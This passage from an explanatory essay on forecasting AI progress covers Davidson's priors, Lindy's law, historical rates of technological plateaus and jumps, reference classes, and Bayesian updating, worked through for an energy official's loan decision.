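Here 1/N is the first-trial probability, the chance of success that someone would have given the first trial. The number of failures so far is n, and v is the number of "virtual successes", which sets how firmly someone holds the initial estimate. Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2 and v is 1. If the initial estimate is 1 in 100 a year, a century of failure lowers it to 1 in 200 when v is 1, but only to 1 in 110 when v is 10. Davidson mostly set v to 1.

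N matters far more, and it can't be calculated from a formula. Davidson estimated it from rough comparisons, such as how long scientific fields have taken to reach ambitious goals and how often mathematicians settle well-known conjectures (about 1 in 170 each year). His central value was 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

When v is 1, the chance of success within the next t trials is t/(N − 1 + n + t). If N is 300 and there have been 64 failures, the chance for the next 16 years is 16/379, or about 4%. Setting N to 100 would give 9%, and setting it to 1,000 would give 1.5%.

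In the central case, 64 years of failing to build AGI lower the yearly chance of success only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky used this result against the argument that AGI must be far off because people have been trying to build it for decades.

What counts as a trial matters more. Davidson compared three definitions, all with a 1956 start.

| One trial | Central estimate for AGI by 2036 |
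|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% |
| A 1% rise in the total years of work that AI researchers have done | 8% |
| A 1% rise in the compute used for the largest AI system | 15% |

The estimates based on research and compute are higher because Davidson expected both to grow fast, which means more trials per year. Each 1% increase counts as a trial, so a quantity that doubles in a year produces about 70 trials. Using compute as the unit assumes that compute causes progress.

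Davidson started with a weight of 30% on each definition and 10% on AGI being impossible, and arrived at a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave probabilities from 1% to 18% for 2036.

Those figures are now out of date. They describe what someone could reasonably have believed around 2020 if they had been isolated since 1956 and told each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI had arrived. In a review that Epoch AI published in January 2023 and later updated, the median date from Davidson's method was later than 2100, compared with 2052 for a model based on how much computing brains and evolution have done, and 2043 in the updated forecast of a team of experienced forecasters.

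The average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, has since fallen from about 50 years until AGI to about five within five years, according to a chart reproduced in *Broad Timelines* by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord's median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, which implies about a 50% chance by then. Moving from Davidson's 8% to about 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of between 11 and 12, if we ignore the small differences in date and definition. That is a lot of evidence, but not an absurd amount for several years in which AI systems went from writing short passages of text to proving famous conjectures.

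Davidson thought the method's near-term numbers were too high because it ignored the fact that the AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. By 2026, ignoring the state of AI made the numbers too low. Ord notes that people already disagree about whether current systems count as AGI, and that a February article in *Nature* argued that they do.

### Gott's argument and Lindy's law

Davidson's method estimates when something will first happen. Another rule uses only a trend's age to estimate when the trend will stop, which is the question for a plateau or a decline.

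The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of this method when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) recounts his reasoning that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence. If it did, the Wall would last at least another two years and eight months, but no more than another 24 years. The Wall came down 20 years later, and Gott published the method in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993).

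The same reasoning gives the chance that a trend which has lasted T years will end within t more. Suppose the present is equally likely to be any point in the trend's whole life. The share of that life already over is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the trend lasts exactly t more years, that share is T/(T + t), and if it ends sooner, the share is larger. So the trend ends within t years whenever the share is above T/(T + t), and the chance of that is:

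1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

In odds, this is t to T. When t equals T, the chance is 50%, so the trend is as likely as not to last as long again. This is Lindy's law, which the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named after an anecdote about comedians' careers and a delicatessen called Lindy's. Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that "as long again" has to be the median, because the formula leaves a small chance of extremely long survival, which makes the mean infinite.

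Sevilla and Erdil derived the same formula for survival, T/(T + t), from Laplace's rule, without assuming anything about when the observer turns up. Ord explains why the two derivations agree. If a trend has a fixed but unknown risk of ending each year, every year it survives is evidence that the risk is low. Its expected remaining life therefore grows even though the actual risk has not changed.

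In May 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten applied Lindy's law to scaling, which means improving AI by training larger models with more data and compute. Counting from 2019, scaling had lasted seven years, so the chance that it would end within another two was 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. Alexander offered this as a default for people who treat AI as a complete mystery. He described the usual starting date of 2019 as somewhat arbitrary, and other dates give very different answers.

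| Trend counted from | Age in 2026 | Ends within two years | Ends within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, when the faster growth in METR's time horizons began | 2 years | 50% | 67% |
| 2019, the usual start of the scaling era | 7 years | 22% | 36% |
| 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 14 years | 13% | 22% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 years | 3% | 5% |

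The dates matter so much because they belong to different trends. Time horizons could stop growing at their post-2024 rate while scaling continues, and scaling could end while researchers keep making slower progress, as they did in the 1980s. Anyone using the formula should therefore first specify which trend might end. If the question is whether progress will continue steadily at the recent rate, the most relevant row may be the one with the shortest history, which also has the highest chance of an end.

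A trend can end in acceleration as well as in plateau or decline. A time horizon that has been doubling every seven months departs from its trend if it starts doubling every three months. Alexander's 22% therefore has to cover all three outcomes, and Lindy's law gives no way to divide it among them.

### Whether the argument survives its objections

**The observer's timing is not random.** In a 2012 comment on the space exploration website Centauri Dreams, a reader objected to Gott's forecasts about spaceflight because the time at which people ask the question is related to its answer. The objection applies to AI too, since far more people ask whether progress will last now than did in 2019. If the number of people asking doubles every year until the trend ends, about half of everyone who ever asks will do so in the final year. Someone asking in year seven who assumed there was nothing special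 about their place among the askers would put the chance of an end within a year at 50%. If they instead assumed there was nothing special about the year, they would put it at one in eight. Gott's principle doesn't determine which assumption to use.

In a later paper with the same main title, Caves (2008) identifies a more basic mistake. If you observe many things at random moments, about half will be in the first half of their lives, but this doesn't mean that a particular thing whose age you know has a 50% chance of lasting as long again. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to colleagues and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Gott would win, at two-to-one odds in his favour, if the dog lived to twice its current age. He declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died without reaching that age.

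Gott's method has nonetheless done well in tests. According to Ord, Gott made predictions for 44 Broadway plays, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 closed within the 95% range. The range also held for about 94% of 313 world leaders. These results don't contradict the dog example, because Gott made predictions for everything running on a given day, whatever its age. Across a whole human population the method is also right on average, but it gives babies far too little time and 90-year-olds far too much. Someone asking about AI has a single trend of known age, as in Caves's bet.

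The formula can still be justified in a way that avoids this objection. Caves shows that it follows if you have no idea of the relevant timescale, and so would be no more surprised by a trend that lasted weeks than by one that lasted centuries.

**People chose the trend because it is striking.** Suppose 1,000 technologies began to improve rapidly in 2019, and each had a 50% chance of losing momentum every year. After seven years only about eight would still be improving rapidly, and those would be the ones everybody discussed. Gott's formula gives each of them a one-in-eight chance of stopping within a year, but the true chance is one in two. Someone who had tracked all 1,000 would not make this mistake. The example is extreme, but the general remedy is to count the technologies that stopped improving as well as the famous survivors.

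**We do know something about the causes.** This is the most serious objection. Ord writes that Gott's argument depends on "knowing exactly nothing", and Caves would restrict the formula to cases with no identifiable timescale. In one of Caves's examples, a timer that you know will run for 30 minutes has been ticking for 20. Gott's formula gives a two-thirds chance of at least ten more minutes, but you know that exactly ten are left.

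Nobody knows how long the current AI boom will last, but some of its limits can be estimated. For example, research budgets could keep tripling for only about five years without much faster economic growth. Limits like this make another 70 years at the present rate very hard to believe, so the 5% in the table's last row is not a serious estimate for the current boom.

Davidson's formula, which is Gott's formula with N − 1 extra years added to the trend's age, can include some knowledge of this kind. A forecaster who thought that trends like this one usually last for decades could add 20 years to its current seven, which would lower the chance of an end within four years from 36% to 13%. But extra years can only lower the chance, so they cannot represent a limit that gets closer as spending grows, which is what many people who expect a plateau have in mind.

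Alexander accepts that a model of the causes is better than Lindy's law when there is one, and he uses the law mainly to challenge people who predict an early plateau without giving a reason. It works well for that purpose, because if AI is a mystery to them, they have no grounds for confidence that the trend will end next year.

### Reporting a range of priors

A forecaster who cannot choose between the starting dates could keep them all by using imprecise probability, which represents a belief as a set of priors and reports the lowest and highest probabilities in the set. An official who accepts 1956, 2012 and 2019 as reasonable starting dates would put the chance of an end within four years at 5% to 36%. Davidson's range of 1% to 18% for AGI by 2036 is similar, although Davidson also combined different sets of inputs into a single estimate.

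The official's range does not assign a definite probability to every period, so it differs from a single forecast spread over many years. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now. Ord is very uncertain about the date, but his forecast is still one prior that assigns a definite probability to every period.

A range is useful because it shows how much evidence supports a probability. A coin that has landed heads in half of 10,000 throws and a coin that nobody has thrown might both be given a 50% chance of heads, but only the first estimate is based on evidence. With a set of priors, the first coin gets a narrow range and the second a wide one.

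One drawback is that new evidence can widen the range. The official's two extremes, expressed as odds, are 4 to 70 and 4 to 7. If new evidence is four times as likely when the trend is about to end as when it isn't, the odds become 16 to 70 and 16 to 7, and "5% to 36%" becomes "19% to 70%". As long as everyone agrees on the likelihood ratio, the odds at one end stay ten times those at the other, however much evidence comes in. The range becomes narrow only when the evidence is strong enough to push both ends close to 0% or 100%; a likelihood ratio of 100, for example, would give 85% to 98%.

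Someone who tried to express total ignorance by including every prior from 0% to 100% would never learn anything, because no evidence can change a prior of 0% or 100%. The official therefore has to leave some priors out, which takes the same sort of judgement as choosing one. For example, including 2024 as a starting date would raise the top of the range from 36% to 67%.

A range may also fail to settle a decision. Suppose the loan guarantee is worth giving only if the chance of the trend ending within four years is below 20%. The official should then sign if the right figure is 5% and refuse if it is 36%, and needs another rule to choose between them, such as preparing for the worst prior in the set. If the threshold were 50%, all three starting dates would favour signing, so the official would not need to decide when the trend began.

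## How often technologies plateau, and which comparisons suit AI

An official who can't decide when the current AI trend began could look instead at how often other technologies stopped improving. Several groups have made rough counts, but the official still has to judge which technologies are similar enough to AI to count.

### Eleven performance records

AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) is the most direct count of plateaus. AI Impacts, a research group that uses the history of technology to inform forecasts about AI, examined 11 measures of performance, including the fuel efficiency of farm tractors, the longest bridge span and the land speed record. It found 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years. The plateaus ranged from 5 to 53 years.

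The record for the brightest artificial light did not change from 1943 until the first lasers, around 1960. Lasers then raised it about ten-billion-fold in 16 years, before progress stopped in 1976 for 19 years. During those 16 years the record grew about fourfold a year, slightly faster than METR's time horizons have grown since 2019, so rapid growth does not rule out a long halt. But the laser record had doubled about 33 times before it stopped, whereas time horizons have doubled about 13 times since 2019.

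The land speed record levelled off three times in a century: for 12 years from 1909, 24 years from 1939 and 27 years from 1970.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, work only when cold. Physicists spent decades finding ones that worked at slightly higher temperatures, and they took a theory from 1957 to mean that none could work above about 30 kelvin. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) recounts that a new family of ceramics then raised the record to around 125 kelvin between 1986 and 1988, where it stood for 27 years. Forecasters would soon have been wrong if they had trusted the theoretical limit in 1985 or extrapolated the new pace in 1988.

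AI Impacts lists several possible causes of plateaus. Some technologies approach a physical limit, such as the maximum efficiency of a heat engine, or grow as large as is practical. Cheap fuel gives manufacturers less reason to build efficient tractors. Governments regulate a technology or move researchers to other work, as many did during the Second World War. The technology scholar Devendra Sahal described the cause that seems most relevant to AI. He argued that engineers improve one basic design until they can improve it little further, and progress then stalls until there is a new design.

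Twenty-three periods of progress averaging 20 years make about 460 years, during which 18 plateaus began, or about 4% a year. If that yearly chance is constant, the chance that a plateau begins is about 15% within four years and about 65% within the 26 years it would take to build the power station and repay the loan. The 11 technologies also spent about 45% of the time on a plateau.

These figures are only a rough guide. AI Impacts took the series from a book on innovation and its own earlier research, so the series are not a random sample. It judged the plateaus by eye, without statistical tests, and in two of the 18, particle accelerators kept improving, but more slowly. Several plateaus overlap with the Second World War, so they are not independent. All the records also count equally, although far more money depends on the efficiency of power stations than on the land speed record.

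### Shorter waits between improvements

A technology can stand still for a few years without entering a long plateau. Sood, James and colleagues collected 804 years of data on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries (*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, 2012). They tracked the best product on sale for each technology and found that performance rose in steps, with flat stretches in between. The average wait for the next step ranged from 1.25 years for magnetic storage to almost 20 years for incandescent bulbs, with a median of about four and a half years.

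Sood and colleagues then tried to forecast the last five years of each series from the earlier data. Predicting no change worked better than an exponential trend or any of three kinds of S-curve. Only their own model, which predicts steps and waits, did better, though not on every measure. Trend extrapolation did poorly, which makes sense if a typical technology improves only about once in five years.

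Since 2024, new AI models have beaten the previous best time horizon several times a year. Two years without a new record would be ordinary for batteries but very unusual for AI, so it would be stronger evidence of a plateau in AI.

### Testing extrapolation on 53 technologies

Trends look more reliable in *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which tests them on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. Farmer and Lafond forecast costs from past dates, using only the few years of data before each date and assuming that the average rate of change would continue. They made more than 6,000 such forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, and compared them with what happened.

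Their model is a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, which is negative if costs are falling. Each year also brings a random shock of typical size K. The shocks are permanent, meaning that costs do not tend to return to the old trend line after a bad year. If the forecaster has m years of past changes and looks τ years ahead, then, leaving out a small correction:

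expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in brackets comes from future shocks, which add up, and the second comes from misjudging the drift, an error that grows with every year of the forecast. With five years of past data, the bracket equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 10 for five years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the bracket, so it is about three times as large at five years as at one, and about nine times as large at twenty.

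Actual errors grew in roughly this way, although the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts. A good year made another good year more likely, and the formula fitted well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that. Some of the trends broke during the period, which affected the errors. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks, but they concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

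In the model, a technology's cost can also stay flat for several years without any special cause. The cost of solar modules fell by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about 15%. Farmer and Lafond's full formula gives about a 17% chance that modules are no cheaper after four years, even if the underlying trend has not changed. For transistors, which fell by about 40% a year with shocks of about 24%, the chance is well under 1%. The risk of a flat spell therefore depends on how fast a technology improves relative to the size of its shocks. Fast-improving technologies also tended to have larger shocks, so faster improvement reduces the risk less than it would if shocks were the same size for every technology.

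These results are little help in estimating how often technologies stop improving altogether, because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs were not clearly falling. The results also cover costs, not capability, and the price of running an AI system of a given quality could keep falling for years after the best systems stopped getting better. That would matter to the energy official, since cheaper AI could increase the demand for power.

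### How often progress jumps

Some people who expect acceleration are thinking of a sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for jumps in 38 technological trends. It measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record has been rising by 2 units a year and suddenly gains 200 more than expected, that is a jump of 100 years.

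Ten events produced a jump that stood out clearly from the earlier trend and equaled at least a century of progress at the earlier rate. The atomic bomb was the largest in the twentieth century. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

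Other jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes gained speed and range for years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. In 1919 one flew across at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Economic use of AI could jump similarly if systems improve gradually until companies can trust them to do a whole job without supervision.

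Large, clear jumps appeared in 32% of the trends, at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends in which it expected to find jumps. It calls its results a loose upper bound. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Sempere judged that 12 of them had undergone a big jump and guessed that about 4, or 8%, would meet AI Impacts' standard. An AI Impacts researcher replied that some entries on the list, such as robotics, cover many separate technologies, which makes a jump easier to find.

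The two AI trends in the AI Impacts study, chess ratings and image recognition, contained no jump equal to even ten years of progress. AI Impacts wrote in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) that it knew of no compelling reason to put the chance of a large jump in AI above the very low base rate, but noted that many others disagreed.

But measuring jumps in years of progress makes them almost impossible to find in a fast-moving field. Time horizons have grown 3.6-fold a year since 2019, and at that rate ten years of progress is a gain of more than 300,000-fold. If a new model raised the best time horizon 50-fold overnight, AI Impacts would record a jump of about three years, too small to count. The low base rate is therefore weak evidence against a sudden change in what AI can do.

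A lasting change in the rate of progress is closer to acceleration than a single jump is. Grace counted 15 trends out of 38 whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. The land speed record, for instance, rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars arrived and by 164 a year afterwards. Grace describes the link as a quick observation that needs checking. If the link is real, a jump in AI capability would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old rate.

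### Capabilities that people lost or gave up

The datasets on plateaus and jumps can't provide a base rate for decline, because most of them track the best result so far, which can't go down. If people lost the ability to build long bridges, a chart of the longest span ever built would show a plateau.

Some of the jumps that Grace describes were followed by losses:

- After the Egyptian pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.
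- The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month in 1858. The next working cable came eight years later, and in the meantime messages went by ship again.
- In the First World War, Germany built a gun that could fire shells 25 miles into the air. Its army dismantled the guns before withdrawing and never handed one over to the Allies.

A more recent example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that British Airways and Air France retired in 2003. No airline has offered passenger flights as fast since then.

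Only the telegraph cable failed for technical reasons. In the other cases, people stopped paying for the capability or decided to give it up, which is also how a decline in AI would most likely happen.

Costs give a slightly better count because they can rise as well as fall. Of Farmer and Lafond's original 66 technologies, only crude oil and nuclear power had an upward cost trend. The cost of oil rose only slightly, but the cost of nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled. Farmer and Lafond note that making power cleaner and safer has added to its cost. Safety requirements could likewise make AI more expensive without making it less capable.

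Two cases in 66 are too few to give a reliable rate, and they don't include collapses in funding. AI's own history is the closest record of such collapses. The field has had two well-known winters in the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop, or about 3% a year, which implies an 11% chance of another within four years. That estimate rests on only two events, both from when the field was tiny and depended far more on governments. The base rate for decline is therefore weaker than those for acceleration and plateau, and a forecaster should give decline a wide range rather than a low number.

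### The outside view and its critics

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways of forecasting. Forecasters who take the inside view work from the details of the case, such as the tasks left to do and the people available, while those who take the outside view ignore most of those details and look at how similar cases turned out. Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum that expected to finish in about two years but took eight. After the team made its estimate, one member recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

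Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a planning procedure called reference class forecasting. A planner chooses a class of past projects and bases the forecast on the distribution of their results. If half of comparable railways ran at least 40% over budget, a planner who wants an even chance of staying within budget adds 40% to the engineers' estimate. The method suits railways because many have been built and planners tend to repeat the same optimistic mistakes.

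Base rates are harder to apply to AI because people don't agree on which class of technologies to compare it with. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and the data don't show which class is right, as with the two base rates for power stations that served one industry or many. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But narrow classes contain few cases, and there may be no single narrowest one. For example, AI belongs both to the technologies that have improved more than threefold a year and to those that have attracted hundreds of billions of dollars, and neither class contains the other.

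In an example from the LessWrong page *inside outside view*, one person forecasts the effects of the internet by comparing it with the invention of agriculture, while another compares it with television. Both claim to be taking the outside view, and neither has a way to persuade the other.

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-authored *AI 2027*, asked people to stop using the term "outside view" and name the specific method they were using instead. He listed eight things that people called the outside view, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The other methods may be reasonable, but sharing the name gives them credibility based on evidence about reference classes, which does not apply to them.

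One reviewer of the essay replied that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful concept, and that asking people what they mean would be enough. Another still found the two terms helpful for separating arguments about patterns from arguments about causes. Kokotajlo's request seems right for forecasts about AI, where "the outside view says it will plateau" could refer to the 18 plateaus that AI Impacts counted or to a vague sense that things usually plateau.

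Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a comparison is only an analogy, not a reference class, if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other. AI easily passes this test against AI Impacts' 11 series, but mainly because tractors, lasers and bridges have so little in common, so the class can provide little more than a starting point.

### Four classes that could include AI

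Large language models could be a single design that engineers are steadily improving, like the tractor. Four of the AI Impacts series fit this description: tractors, locomotives, steam power stations and fibre-optic cables. Together they had 6 plateaus in about 124 years of progress, which implies an 18% chance of a new plateau within four years. Such a plateau could last a long time, because it ends only when somebody finds a better design. Tractor efficiency stopped rising in 1940 and had not started rising again when the data ended 30 years later.

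AI could instead be compared to whole fields that advance through successive methods, since it has already moved from hand-written rules to neural networks and then to reasoning models. On this comparison, a plateau in one method would be a pause until the next.

The length of such pauses varies enormously. Light intensity and land speed, which both depended on new methods, had 5 plateaus in only 74 years of progress. Computing also depended on new methods but did far better. Information storage went from punch cards to tape to disks, and processing went from mechanical calculators to vacuum tubes to chips. Nagy and colleagues found that doubling times shrank over the long run for all six of their measures. They were not looking for plateaus, and gaps in their data could hide short ones, but none of the measures halted for long.

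Demand may explain much of the difference. Businesses kept paying for faster computers, while few people needed a car that could break the sound barrier. AI is closer to computing in this respect, at least while its revenue keeps growing. But computing is one of the most successful technologies in history, so a forecaster who compares AI only with computing has picked the comparison for its outcome. Nagy and colleagues doubted that the trends could last.

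**General-purpose technologies** are those, such as steam power and electricity, that spread through most of the economy. There are too few of them to calculate how often they plateau, but they show that use can keep growing after performance stops improving. The efficiency of steam power stations stopped rising in 1960, but Americans used more electricity every year of the 1960s. If AI follows the same pattern, demand for computing and power could grow for decades after the best systems level off. This may be the most useful of the four comparisons for the official deciding about the power station, although it has the least data.

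**Research programmes.** AI is also an effort by scientists to reach an ambitious goal. The closest comparisons are superconductors and particle accelerators, which had 3 plateaus in about 138 combined years of progress, counting two periods when accelerators only slowed. That rate implies an 8% chance of a plateau within four years. Scientists in these fields often kept going because they could build a larger machine or try another material. AI companies can do much the same, but they now spend so much that they depend on investors as well as on science.

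### A rule for combining the classes

Forecasters often combine several methods and weight them by intuition. Kokotajlo says the results of forecasting tournaments do not support this practice. Intuitive weights also make it easy for forecasters to reach the answer they already wanted. The following rule makes that harder.

1. Fix the outcome and the period first. Here the outcome is that a halt of at least five years in the best AI capability begins within the next four years.
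2. Choose the classes before looking up their rates. If a comparison fails Yudkowsky's test, call it an analogy and give it no number.
3. Add 2 plateaus and 50 years of progress to each class. This starts every class at the overall rate of 4% a year and lets its own record pull it away. A class with a long record moves a lot, and a class with no data stays where it is.
4. Average the results with equal weights, and report the lowest and highest alongside the average.

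The table applies the rule. For fields of successive methods, it adds 300 years without a plateau, about a century each for storing, sending and processing information.

| Class | Plateaus | Years of progress | Chance within four years, from the class alone | Chance after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single devices | 6 | 124 | 18% | 17% |
| Fields of successive methods | 5 | 374 | 5% | 6% |
| General-purpose technologies | No count | No count | None | 15% |
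| Research programmes | 3 | 138 | 8% | 10% |

The average is about 12%, with a range from 6% to 17%. The additions in step 3 are a matter of judgement, but halving them leaves the average at 12%. Dropping computing from the second class raises that class to 21% and the average to about 16%.

Lindy's law gave a 36% chance of any departure from the trend in the same four years, if the trend is counted from 2019. That figure includes acceleration and modest slowdowns, whereas the 12% covers only long halts.

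The biggest doubt about this figure is whether calendar years are the right unit. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared two ways of forecasting the costs of 51 products. One assumed that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, and the other that they do so each time total production doubles. The two did about equally well because production had usually grown at a steady rate, so it doubled at regular intervals. It is therefore hard to tell from history whether time or effort drives progress.

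The two could give very different answers for AI, since research inputs have roughly tripled each year. If a method runs out after a certain amount of effort, AI is approaching that point much faster than tractors or bridges did, and 12% is too low. But more effort could also bring the next method sooner. Sood and colleagues found that newer technologies improved in larger steps with shorter waits, which suggests that a plateau in AI might be shorter than the 21-year average in the older records.

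## How to update on new evidence

Base rates give the energy official starting probabilities, which should change as news about AI arrives. The size of each change should depend on how much more likely the news was under some stories than under others. The odds form of Bayes' rule compares two stories at a time, and a slightly longer version compares all of them together.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The official starts with a 25% chance of acceleration, 40% of steady continuation, 25% of a plateau beginning about now, 5% of decline, and 5% for "none of these". An official who trusted the record of other technologies would give a plateau a lower starting probability, but the method would be the same.

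Before the year begins, the official writes down, for each hypothesis, the probability that the best time horizon will at least quadruple that year. If it does, the official multiplies each hypothesis's prior by this probability, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of quadrupling | Prior × likelihood | Probability if it quadruples | Probability if it doesn't |
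|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 25% | 0.9 | 0.225 | 37% | 6% |
| Steady continuation | 40% | 0.8 | 0.320 | 53% | 20% |
| Plateau | 25% | 0.15 | 0.0375 | 6% | 54% |
| Decline | 5% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.4% | 12% |
| None of these | 5% | 0.4 | 0.020 | 3% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.605 | | |

The quadrupling nearly rules out the plateau. Acceleration rises from 25% to 37%, and continuation rises too, because the probability the plateau lost is split between them. The quadrupling favors acceleration over continuation only slightly, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 to 0.8, or 1.125. If the same likelihoods applied every year, the time horizon would have to quadruple four years in a row before acceleration became as probable as continuation.

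A year without a quadrupling would change the official's view more, raising the probability of a plateau to 54%. The official gave such a year a 39.5% chance, which is 1 minus the 0.605 in the table. For any hypothesis, the average of the two possible updated probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, equals the prior. So nobody can expect in advance that new evidence will raise the probability of the hypothesis they favour.

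The result also depends on what the official means by steady continuation. METR's time horizons have grown 3.6-fold a year since 2019 and 6.9-fold a year since 2023. Someone who counts the slower rate as steady should expect growth just short of a quadrupling, and might give the quadrupling a likelihood of 0.4 under continuation. The same evidence would then make acceleration more likely than continuation, at 51% to 36%. Similarly, a plateau that begins in 2029 is compatible with rapid growth in 2027, so this test would barely change its probability.

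Similar evidence already exists. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about three and a half hours in August 2025, and nine months later an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. If an official chooses priors in December 2026 with those figures in mind, updating on them again would count them twice.

### Mistakes that distort the update

People often treat results from several tests as independent evidence when the tests mostly measure the same thing. In the example, the quadrupling favours continuation over a plateau by a factor of about 5. If two other coding tests also showed big gains, each with the same factor, multiplying all three would give a factor of about 150. But a model that does well on one coding test usually does well on the others. Once the official knows the first result, each of the other gains might be 95% likely under continuation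 and 70% likely under a plateau, so the combined factor would be only about 10.

Commentary can create the same illusion. METR published its assessment of research at Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Within eight days, Cotra, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Lorica (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026) and Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) had all written about it. Their arguments differ, but someone who reads all four has seen evidence from only one investigation of one company.

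Another mistake is to choose the likelihoods after seeing the result. Suppose the time horizon quadruples, and someone who had forecast a plateau decides that a last burst of progress was always likely. They raise the likelihood of that result under a plateau from 0.15 to 0.6, so their probability of a plateau falls only from 25% to 21%.

Anthropic's safety policy shows how to avoid changing what counts as acceleration. It defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and requires that AI, not just extra compute, be a plausible cause. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, while the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. They can disagree about whether Anthropic has met the definition, but neither can easily change it.

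Reserving 5% for "none of these" lets the official notice when all four hypotheses are failing. Suppose the official sees a result that was 2% likely under each of the four and 50% likely under something else. "None of these" then rises from 5% to 57%, and the official knows to look for a new explanation. Without the reserve, the official would divide all the probability among four hypotheses that explain the result poorly.

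A delayed release is weak evidence of a slowdown. A company might hold back a model because it was disappointing, because it needs more safety testing, or because there are too few chips to serve customers. If a delay is 30% likely in a plateau and 25% likely otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and the official should barely change their forecast. Public results lag by weeks even when a launch is ordinary. In observations dated 23 September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but it did not publish them until 9 November. Someone watching only public results in October would have missed that step.

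### Which observations separate the stories best

The ideal test of the feedback loop would hold compute fixed and measure how much the best model a company could train improved each quarter. The gains would grow under acceleration, stay about the same under continuation and shrink in a plateau. No company publishes such a series. METR's work at Anthropic is the nearest substitute because, as Lorica reports, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. METR also thought that factors other than AI assistance had probably played a larger role in late 2025, which makes it harder to attribute the whole year's speed-up to a strengthening feedback loop.

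Experiments can measure AI's effect on research more directly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of working time to make the same training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Fixing the task avoids a problem with OpenAI's internal records, in which researchers choose which tasks to give agents.

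The pilot covered only one task, which could be graded with a stopwatch. It also compared two AI models, so it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it. A single result of this kind fits both acceleration and continuation. A series of such results would be far more useful, because it would show whether each year's models add a bigger speed-up than the previous year's.

The table ranks the main observations, starting with those that would best separate acceleration from continuation.

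| Observation | What it can separate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gains at fixed compute | All the stories about capability, and especially acceleration from continuation | Outsiders depend on what companies disclose |
| Repeated measurements of research speed-up | Acceleration from continuation | Experiments cover a few tasks, and surveys rely on researchers' own estimates |
| Whole jobs done to an employer's standard | Broad progress from progress only where answers are easy to check | Grading is slow, so samples are small |
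| Growth in time horizons | A plateau from everything faster | Too few long tasks to measure the best models |
| Revenue | Growing use from falling use | Can rise for years after capability levels off |
| Investment | A decline in funding from everything else | Follows expectations about capability, which may be wrong |
| A record on a popular test, or a delayed release | Very little | Likely under almost every story |

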